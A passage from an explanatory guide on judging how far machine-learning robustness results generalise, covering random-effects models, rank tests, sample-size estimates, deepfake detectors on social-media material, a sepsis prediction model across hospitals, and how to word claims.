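### When settings share an architecture or a dataset

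Most real panels test a few architectures on the same few datasets. The gains are then not independent, because a dataset that suits the defence raises every gain measured on it. A crossed random-effects model allows for this:

g(a, d, s) = m + A(a) + D(d) + AD(a, d) + noise(a, d, s)

Here g is the gain on architecture a and dataset d with seed s, and m is the average gain. As before, A, D and AD measure how the gain depends on the architecture, on the dataset and on their pairing. "Crossed" means the same architectures appear with several datasets. "Random effects" means the tested architectures represent a larger population, so the model treats each A(a) as a draw from a normal distribution with variance σ²_A, and it treats D and AD the same way, each with its own variance. The analyst estimates these variances, which describe how much gains vary among untested architectures and datasets.

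With p architectures, q datasets, every combination tested and n seeds for each,

variance of the mean gain = σ²_A/p + σ²_D/q + σ²_AD/(p × q) + σ²_noise/(p × q × n)

Suppose the 1.05 of variance between settings consists of 0.60 from architectures, 0.30 from datasets and 0.15 from their interaction. With five seeds throughout, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Design | Settings | Standard error of the mean gain |
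|---|---|---|
| 8 architectures, each on a dataset of its own | 8 | 0.38 |
| 4 architectures × 2 datasets | 8 | 0.57 |
| 4 architectures × 20 datasets | 80 | 0.41 |
| 4 architectures × unlimited datasets | Unlimited | 0.39 |
| 8 architectures × 8 datasets | 64 | 0.34 |

Eight unrelated settings give a better estimate of the average gain than 80 settings that use only four architectures. But the eight settings can't show whether a low gain comes from the architecture or the dataset, since both change each time. Crossing architectures with datasets is worthwhile when the team needs to find out what the gain depends on. In OOD detection, for example, the match between network and detector mattered more than either alone, and researchers have to cross the two to find that out.

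The model's prediction can be narrower when the study already includes part of the setting. For a new dataset and a new architecture, true gains vary around the overall average with a standard deviation of √1.05 ≈ 1.02 points. For a new dataset and an architecture already in the study, only the dataset and interaction variances remain, so true gains vary around that architecture's own average with a standard deviation of √0.45 ≈ 0.67 points.

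Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same ceiling in real data on AI agents. They applied this kind of statistical model to 22 benchmarks in which a language model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. The original leaderboards had usually tested only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Reliability, scored from 0 to 1, measures how well a ranking of language models would hold up under new tasks and scaffolds. Even unlimited extra tasks would raise it by at most about 0.1, but spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

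A ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 are closer to one architecture than to three. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among more than 4,000 language models on one leaderboard, many of which are modified copies of a few base models. Analysing related models as independent entries makes the results look more precise than they are. The team can account for this by adding a term for the architecture family to its statistical model.

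A random-effects model can't make up for a thin design. With two datasets, the estimate of σ²_D rests on a single difference.

The choice of model terms also matters. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) gives each dataset a random intercept, which absorbs how hard the dataset is for every method. That shared difficulty already cancels when a gain is calculated, so an intercept alone can't show whether the gain varies between datasets. The study also lets each method's performance depend on measured features of the data, such as the number of observations, which can explain some of the variation between datasets rather than just estimate its size.

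### Rank tests

Papers that compare several methods often use ranks instead of percentage points, partly because a 2-point gap may mean different things on an easy dataset and a hard one. Suppose the team also tests a rival defence in its eight settings. The table gives invented gains over the baseline.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean gain | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
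| Team's defence | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.625 |
| Rival | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 1.625 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |

The Friedman test ranks the methods within each setting, with 1 for the best, and averages the ranks. For k methods and N settings, its statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4]

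where R₁ to R_k are the mean ranks. Here it equals 6.75. If all three methods were equally good, a value above 5.99 would occur only about 5% of the time, so they probably differ.

A follow-up test has to find which ones differ. The Nemenyi test requires two mean ranks to be at least a critical difference apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

With three methods, q is 2.343 and the critical difference is 1.17. The baseline trails both defences by 1.125 in average rank, so no pair differs significantly, even though the Friedman test found a difference among the methods. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) notes that the Nemenyi test often misses real differences when there are few datasets.

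The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods at a time, makes some use of the size of each difference. It gives p = 0.008 for the rival against the baseline and p = 0.055 for the team's defence against the baseline. After Holm's correction for three comparisons, only the rival is significantly better than the baseline. It reaches significance because it helped in every setting, even though its average gain is less than half that of the team's defence.

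The team's defence also shows how little a significance threshold can settle. With the same eight numbers, the confidence interval just excludes zero, while the Wilcoxon test just misses the usual 5% level, and both analyses are reasonable.

The two defences have identical mean ranks, even though one gains more on average and the other never does harm. Rajabinasab and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which method A beats method B by 45 points on 20 datasets and loses by 1 point on 20 others, yet the standard rank analysis can't separate them. They propose weighting each rank by how far the method's score is from the best and worst scores on that dataset, but adding one terrible method would then change every method's weights. Their evidence also comes from artificial scenarios designed to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often the correction matters in practice.

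Ordinary mean ranks have a similar weakness. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) reports that adding or removing one method can change the conclusion about two others. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) gives an example with seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of the classifiers differ significantly when the analysis includes one pair of competitors but not when it includes another, even though the two classifiers' own accuracies do not change.

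A study can report groups of methods that don't differ significantly, instead of naming one winner. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did this for their 22 OOD detectors. They ran the Friedman test, compared every pair of detectors, and linked two detectors if the difference between them was not significant. Each group, or clique, is a set of detectors that are all linked to one another. Cliques can overlap, because A may not differ significantly from B, or B from C, even though A and C do.

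Detectors in the same clique may not be equally good. In a small study, nearly all detectors fall into one large clique because there is too little data to detect their differences. Mixing dissimilar conditions has the same effect. In one case, combining moderately and very unfamiliar images produced a clique of eight detectors, but analysing them separately produced smaller cliques with different members.

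Multiple testing causes the opposite error. With 22 detectors there are 231 pairs, so about 12 pairs would look different at the 5% level even if all the detectors were equal. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier made no correction in their main analysis. When they applied one, every detector in a top clique stayed there, but some that they had excluded might belong there too. Their tests also require a score for every detector in every setting and treat the settings as interchangeable, which is doubtful when several settings share a network.

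### Estimating how many experiments a study needs

Matteucci and colleagues offer a direct way to judge the size of a study. Imagine running it twice, each time with n new experiments drawn from the same population. They define generalisability as the probability that the two runs give similar results:

n-generalisability = probability that distance(X, Y) ≤ ε

X and Y are the two sets of n results, usually rankings of the methods, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as similar. The distance comes from a similarity score between pairs of rankings:

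distance² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

If the two sets look alike, a ranking from X is about as similar to those in Y as to the others in X, and the distance is close to zero.

The similarity score depends on the research question. Suppose three methods tie in one setting, and method 1 wins alone in another. If the question is whether method 1 keeps its place, the two rankings have a similarity of 1, because it is at the top both times. If the question is whether the same methods are always best, the similarity is 1/3, because only one of the three methods is among the best in both settings. A study can therefore include enough settings to answer the first question but too few to answer the second.

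To estimate how many experiments it needs, the team would repeatedly draw two small groups of n experiments each from its existing results and record the distance between the groups. The 95th percentile of these distances shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If it is 0.6 with 10 experiments per group, the team would need about 40 per group to reduce it to 0.3.

Matteucci and colleagues applied this to a benchmark of encoders, which turn categories such as colours into numbers that a model can use. They asked whether the same encoders were always best, and required a 95% probability of similar results. They estimated that the study needed 28 datasets with one type of decision-tree model, and 47 with logistic regression and a different score. The benchmark had used 30 datasets for each, so they judged only the first result generalisable.

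That verdict is less certain than it sounds. In tests on artificial rankings with known answers, estimates from at least 20 preliminary runs were mostly between half and twice the true number. So for the estimate of 28, the true number could be anywhere from 14 to 56, and for the estimate of 47, from about 24 to 94. The method can distinguish a study that needs ten datasets from one that needs a hundred, but not 28 from 30.

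Estimating the required number of datasets works best as a guide during a study. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, simulated an experimenter who adds ten datasets at a time and stops once the number tested reaches the estimated requirement. For one configuration of the encoder benchmark, the experimenter stopped at 20 datasets, with an estimated requirement of 13. Continuing to 40 datasets would have lowered the estimate only to 12.

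A high score means that the study would give similar results if repeated, not that any of the methods works. Matteucci and Neumann found scores close to 1 on language-model tasks that nearly every model failed, because the models tied each time. A high score also doesn't mean that results are the same in every setting. With enough experiments, two runs of the team's study would agree closely because both would find that the defence does harm in about a quarter of settings.

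### When the settings are not a random sample

All these methods assume that the tested settings represent a population, but people choose benchmark datasets because they are free, familiar or small enough to train on. Herrmann and colleagues argue that nobody has defined the population these datasets are supposed to represent, so it is unclear what a significant result on them would generalise to. They cite a study of survival prediction in which almost any method, including a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, score and way of averaging. Matteucci and Neumann accept that their estimates apply beyond the pool of conditions in a study only if that pool is representative.

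The objection is valid for the two intervals. If the team picked settings where it expected the defence to do well, both intervals are too optimistic, and no formula can correct them. However, some conclusions don't depend on random sampling.

The team can still say that the gain varies across the eight settings it tested. If the true gain were the same in all of them, seed noise alone would give the measured gains a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. The actual standard deviation is 1.06 points, nearly four times as large.

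A single well-measured loss would also refute the claim that the defence always helps. The lowest gain, −0.6, isn't quite enough, because with five seeds per method its confidence interval runs from about −1.25 to 0.05, which includes zero. Ten fresh seeds per method would narrow the interval to about ±0.4, so this is one place where more seeds are worth running.

The team can also make its sample closer to random. Almaatouq and colleagues recommend mapping out the possible experiments and then sampling from the map. The team could list 20 commonly trained image classifiers and 15 public datasets, remove the combinations that won't train even without the defence, and pick eight at random that share no architecture or dataset. The intervals would then apply to the combinations on the list. Readers would still have to judge how well the list represents other architectures and datasets, but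 they could see it and object to particular omissions.

Herrmann and colleagues also want researchers to separate exploratory from confirmatory work. If the team notices that the defence does worst on transformers, it can't use the same eight gains to confirm the pattern, because any eight numbers would probably show some pattern. The team needs to test the pattern on new settings, and it should decide how many to use and how to analyse the results before training begins.

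## Testing under the conditions of use and wording the claim

Even a random sample of settings usually comes from public datasets and published attacks. If the team's defence gains 0.9 points on average over eight such settings, someone who runs a marketplace website still can't tell whether it would help on their site. The site's users upload different pictures, its attackers use different methods, and some mistakes there do more harm than others.

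### Realism and breadth

A test is broad if it covers many varied settings, and realistic if its inputs, attackers and costs closely resemble those met in use. A grid of ten architectures and five datasets is broad, but if every cell uses AutoAttack at 8/255, the grid covers only an attacker who can read the weights and changes each pixel slightly. Adding an eleventh architecture wouldn't make that attacker more realistic. A three-month trial at one hospital is realistic but narrow, and extending it by a year wouldn't show what happens at another hospital.

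Real attackers can be both weaker and stronger than the ones in the grid. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter usually can't read the filter's weights, but can crop the picture or write across it, changes that a small per-pixel budget doesn't allow.

Costs can decide whether a real gain is worth having. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, then

accuracy in use = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

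A defence that raises robust accuracy by 2.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points improves accuracy in use only if attackers alter more than 20% of the images. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the defence reduces total harm when attackers alter more than about 2.4% of the images. Both thresholds hold only if real attacks are as effective as those in the test.

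### Deepfake detectors on material from social media

Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings generated or altered with AI. Researchers have mostly tested deepfake detectors on fakes made for research. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The material came from 88 websites, and they gathered it through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, and from posts flagged on X. Seven people labelled the material, tracing items to their original sources where they could, and discarded items they couldn't classify.

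The table gives the AUROC of six of the nine main open-source detectors. The last column shows the result after fine-tuning on 60% of the new material and testing on the rest.

| Detector | Material | Original test data | New material | New material, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
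| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Most of these detectors fell close to chance on the new material. Of the three image detectors, UFD scored lowest on the original data and highest on the new images, but the new order means little because all three scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on those images. One such detector's gain over another on laboratory data would have had almost no value in use.

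Fine-tuning helps show what caused the drop. The audio detectors recovered to about 0.9, so unsuitable training data probably explains much of their failure. Two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. Fine-tuning narrowed that gap to 5.4%. But the gap for videos with altered objects or bodies instead of faces grew from 17.4% to 35.5%, so more data of the same kind did not fix every weakness.

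Even after fine-tuning, audio deepfake detectors were 17.9% less accurate on clips with background music and missed many more fakes. Deepfakes often have added music, but a test built only around gradient attacks would not include it.

The whole drop can't be attributed to newer generators, because topics, languages and editing styles changed at the same time. People also tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of posts. The audio labels favour commercial detectors, the best of which reached 89% accuracy on audio. When the labellers couldn't trace a clip to its source, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

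Poor training explains some of the weak results on images. After fine-tuning, UFD called every image fake and so scored 63% accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) also put a simple classifier on top of a pre-trained network, as UFD does. They reached 79% with a ResNet-50 and 81% with both a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, close to the best commercial detector's 82%. On the ConvNeXt, changing only the initial learning rate changed accuracy on held-out images from 64% to 85%. But they also retrained the whole network, whereas UFD trains a single layer, so tuning doesn't account for all the improvement. They trained their detectors on the same 2024 collection, so their result doesn't show how well such detectors would do on later fakes.

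Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, simulated conditions of use instead of collecting material from real use. They generated more than 500,000 deepfake images with current methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 0.6. In a constructed test, researchers know the labels and can change one thing at a time. This let Pirogov and Artemev show that ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement is enough to lower scores significantly. Collected material is better for finding weaknesses that nobody thought to build into a test, such as the background music.

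More recent reviews describe the same pattern. *VendorBench-100* (2026) calls the evidence on whether laboratory accuracy holds on real-world data "consistently discouraging". *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes that also found a gap.

### A sepsis model at hospitals that did not build it

Performance can vary widely in use without removing a gain. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital records software company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very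 large differences between hospitals.

The change of hospital is only one possible reason for that drop. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write that differences in how researchers defined a sepsis case may also have contributed.

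Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four US health systems on 227,091 patient encounters, using scores the model produced in real time. At each site, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
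| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at all four health systems, on every measure and at every threshold, but the settings needed to use the model differed between them. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

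The model did better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department, which fits earlier evidence that infections caught outside hospital are easier to predict. But with only four sites, Wong and colleagues can't separate the effect of where cases began from differences in how ill the patients were or how many cases had to be excluded.

The cause of the gain is uncertain too. Every site had fine-tuned the second version on its own past patients, so the improvement could come from the new design, the local tuning or both. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* warns that good results on local data may depend on patterns specific to one site. The second version also sent live alerts, whereas the first ran silently. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the alert look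 correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, so this bias was probably small.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same patients at the same hospitals in different ways. They used 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the second version was running silently without local tuning. When they scored it once per hospitalisation, as is usual, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they scored its predictions hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. If the system muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

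The usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis begins, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never develop it. A false alarm two days before onset therefore doesn't count. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for false alarms. The hour-by-hour figure depends on choices too. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window, on locally tuned models. A hospital that wants to know how many alerts its nurses will receive needs results for individual predictions, calculated with its own muting rule.

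### From tested settings to one named target

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) describe generalising as reasoning that starts with internal validity in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*. They object to blaming every drop in performance on out-of-distribution data, since almost any sample fits that description.

Their example is a language model that finds statements in biology abstracts that one protein modifies another. On its test set, 62.5% of the statements it picked were correct. Experts checked 30 of its confident picks from new abstracts and found only 6 correct. A small decision tree that used mainly surface features, such as the distance between the protein names, reproduced most of the model's answers. This suggests that the model had probably learned a shortcut from its original training data, although the agreement doesn't prove it.

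Suppose the marketplace website wants to use the defence in a vision transformer that screens photographs for banned goods. Before assuming that a gain will hold for a new target like this, the team needs some idea of why the gain exists. It can then list the differences between the target and the tested settings, decide which could change the gain, and test those first.

| Difference | Could it change the gain? | First check |
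|---|---|---|
| A vision transformer instead of a ResNet | Yes, since the team's small panel showed almost no gain on transformers | Train it with and without the defence on a sample of the website's photographs |
| Larger photographs | Yes, since the same pixel budget can do more harm | Covered by the same training runs |
| Sellers crop pictures or write across them | Yes, since the defence trained only on small pixel changes | Run both networks on edited pictures that got past the current filter |
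| Only 1% of uploads show banned goods | Hardly, but it changes how many alerts are false | Recalculate from the error rates already measured |
| Newer phone cameras | Possibly, but both networks may lose about equally | Test on recent uploads, last |

If the first row shows no gain, the website can stop testing. If the gain survives the first three rows, the website can run both networks silently on new uploads and have people label a random sample. A sample of 2,000 uploads would contain only about 20 banned items, so the website would also have to deliberately collect suspicious pictures. This second sample would have the same selection problem as *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, so the website should report results for the two samples separately.

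This argument concerns one target, so it can justify a more precise forecast than a prediction interval for an unspecified new setting. It depends on the list being complete, so it is worth showing the list to someone who runs the system every day.

### REFORMS and constraints on generality

The REFORMS checklist of Kapoor and colleagues has 32 items in eight modules, and the last module covers generalisability. Under one of its two items, authors give evidence of external validity, either by testing their claim on new data or by arguing from earlier research and the similarity between two contexts. Under the other, they name contexts in which they don't expect the findings to hold. Both depend on earlier items, in which authors define the population their claim is about and explain why their data represent it.

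A paper on a new defence falls outside the main scope of REFORMS. Kapoor and colleagues note that an earlier checklist for methods papers has no question about the population, because such papers often aim to improve a benchmark score. The REFORMS module on generalisability is still useful for a robustness paper whose claim goes beyond the benchmark.

The item on exceptions draws on a proposal from psychology. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay want every empirical paper to include a statement of constraints on generality, which sets out the limits within which the authors expect their result to hold. Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits of such statements, including conclusions that match the evidence better and a higher chance of successful replication.

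If the team had evidence that its defence works through batch normalisation, it could write: "We expect a gain on other convolutional networks with batch normalisation, but not on networks without it. We have not tested attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount." Each of these statements gives other researchers something to check, unlike a vague remark that results may vary.

### What an audit asks of the evidence

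An auditor has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for a particular claim. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust but doesn't provide a working procedure for checking this. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and added one more after surveying 128 practitioners.

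They start from a claim that names the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions and an acceptance criterion. "This network keeps at least 50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on these images" meets that standard, while "this network is robust" does not. Several of their requirements bear directly on the evidence:

- The data should cover the users, rare cases and operating conditions in the claim, with enough examples of each and a record of where the data came from.
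- The tests should match the kind of robustness being claimed, and auditors should compare the system before and after any fix.
- The audit should report what the fix did to other properties, such as clean accuracy, fairness and computing cost.
- The conclusion should apply only to uses that somebody evaluated, and should mention anything the auditor couldn't inspect, such as another company's model inside the system.
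- Someone should repeat the assessment after important changes to the model, data or operating conditions, or when new attacks appear.

In the survey, 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, but only about 8% of the people invited replied, and general statements of good practice are easy to agree with, so the support is weaker than the figure suggests. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. The requirements don't specify how many architectures or datasets are enough, so the auditor still has to decide.

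An audit often checks an absolute level of performance, whereas the team's claim is about a gain. If the website needs 60% robust accuracy, a defended network with 52% fails, even if its 2-point gain is reliable.

### Three versions of the team's claim

The team might first write, "Our defence makes neural networks more robust." The table gives replacement wording for three levels of evidence, using the invented results from earlier and assuming that they held up under AutoAttack.

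| Evidence | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| One setting, five seeds per method | "Added to adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the defence raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.2). We tested no other architecture or dataset." |
| Four architectures, one dataset | "On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the robust accuracy of two ResNets by about 1.5 to 2 points. Two vision transformers showed no clear change (+0.2 and −0.3). We do not know whether either result holds on other datasets." |
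| Eight settings with different architectures and datasets | "Across eight settings drawn at random from our published list, the defence raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 1.8). In a new setting from the list, we estimate a 23% chance that it lowers robust accuracy, so users should test it first." |

The claim about eight settings has the widest scope but the smallest gain. A reader who saw only the gains might prefer the paper that tested one setting, so the abstract should state the scope next to the gain. If the team did not draw the settings at random, it should say so and leave out the estimate for new settings.

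None of the three versions covers real use. To add that the defence protects a website, the team would need results on the website's own pictures and against its actual attackers.

### Can small groups afford this?

Comparing two methods on ten architectures and five datasets, with five seeds for each method, takes 500 training runs before any tuning. A small university group can reasonably object that only large companies could publish if journals demanded this. Owotogbe and colleagues accept that limited computing can restrict testing and weaken the evidence, and their requirements include making audits practical for organisations with few resources.

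A claim limited to one setting takes the least compute to support, since it needs only ten training runs. However, every potential user then has to find out whether the gain extends to their own network. Releasing the code, the weights and the result of every run makes that easier.

Shared models and data can replace some of the training. Castaneda and colleagues were three graduate students. Using public pre-trained networks and 1,161 training images, they came within a point of the best commercial detector. Shared models help less with a new training defence, because someone must first train the defended networks. Several groups can instead follow one protocol and each contribute results for one or two settings. The four health systems in the sepsis study worked similarly, each analysing its own patients and sharing only the results.

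Testing in stages saves more. Chandra and colleagues couldn't afford to run all 22 commercial detectors on the full collection, so they ran them on a subset and then tested the top three for each type of material on the whole collection. To check a gain, the team should use the first stage to look for failures. It could begin with the two settings most likely to break its defence, using two seeds per method, which takes eight training runs. If the gain disappears, the team can publish the narrower claim along with the failure. If the gain survives, the team could test eight randomly chosen settings, which would take another 32 runs. The first two settings shouldn't count towards the average, because the team didn't choose them at random.

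The objection is therefore a fair reason not to require a full grid from every paper. It doesn't justify a broad claim from a group that could test only one setting, since the group can name that setting in the abstract without running more experiments.
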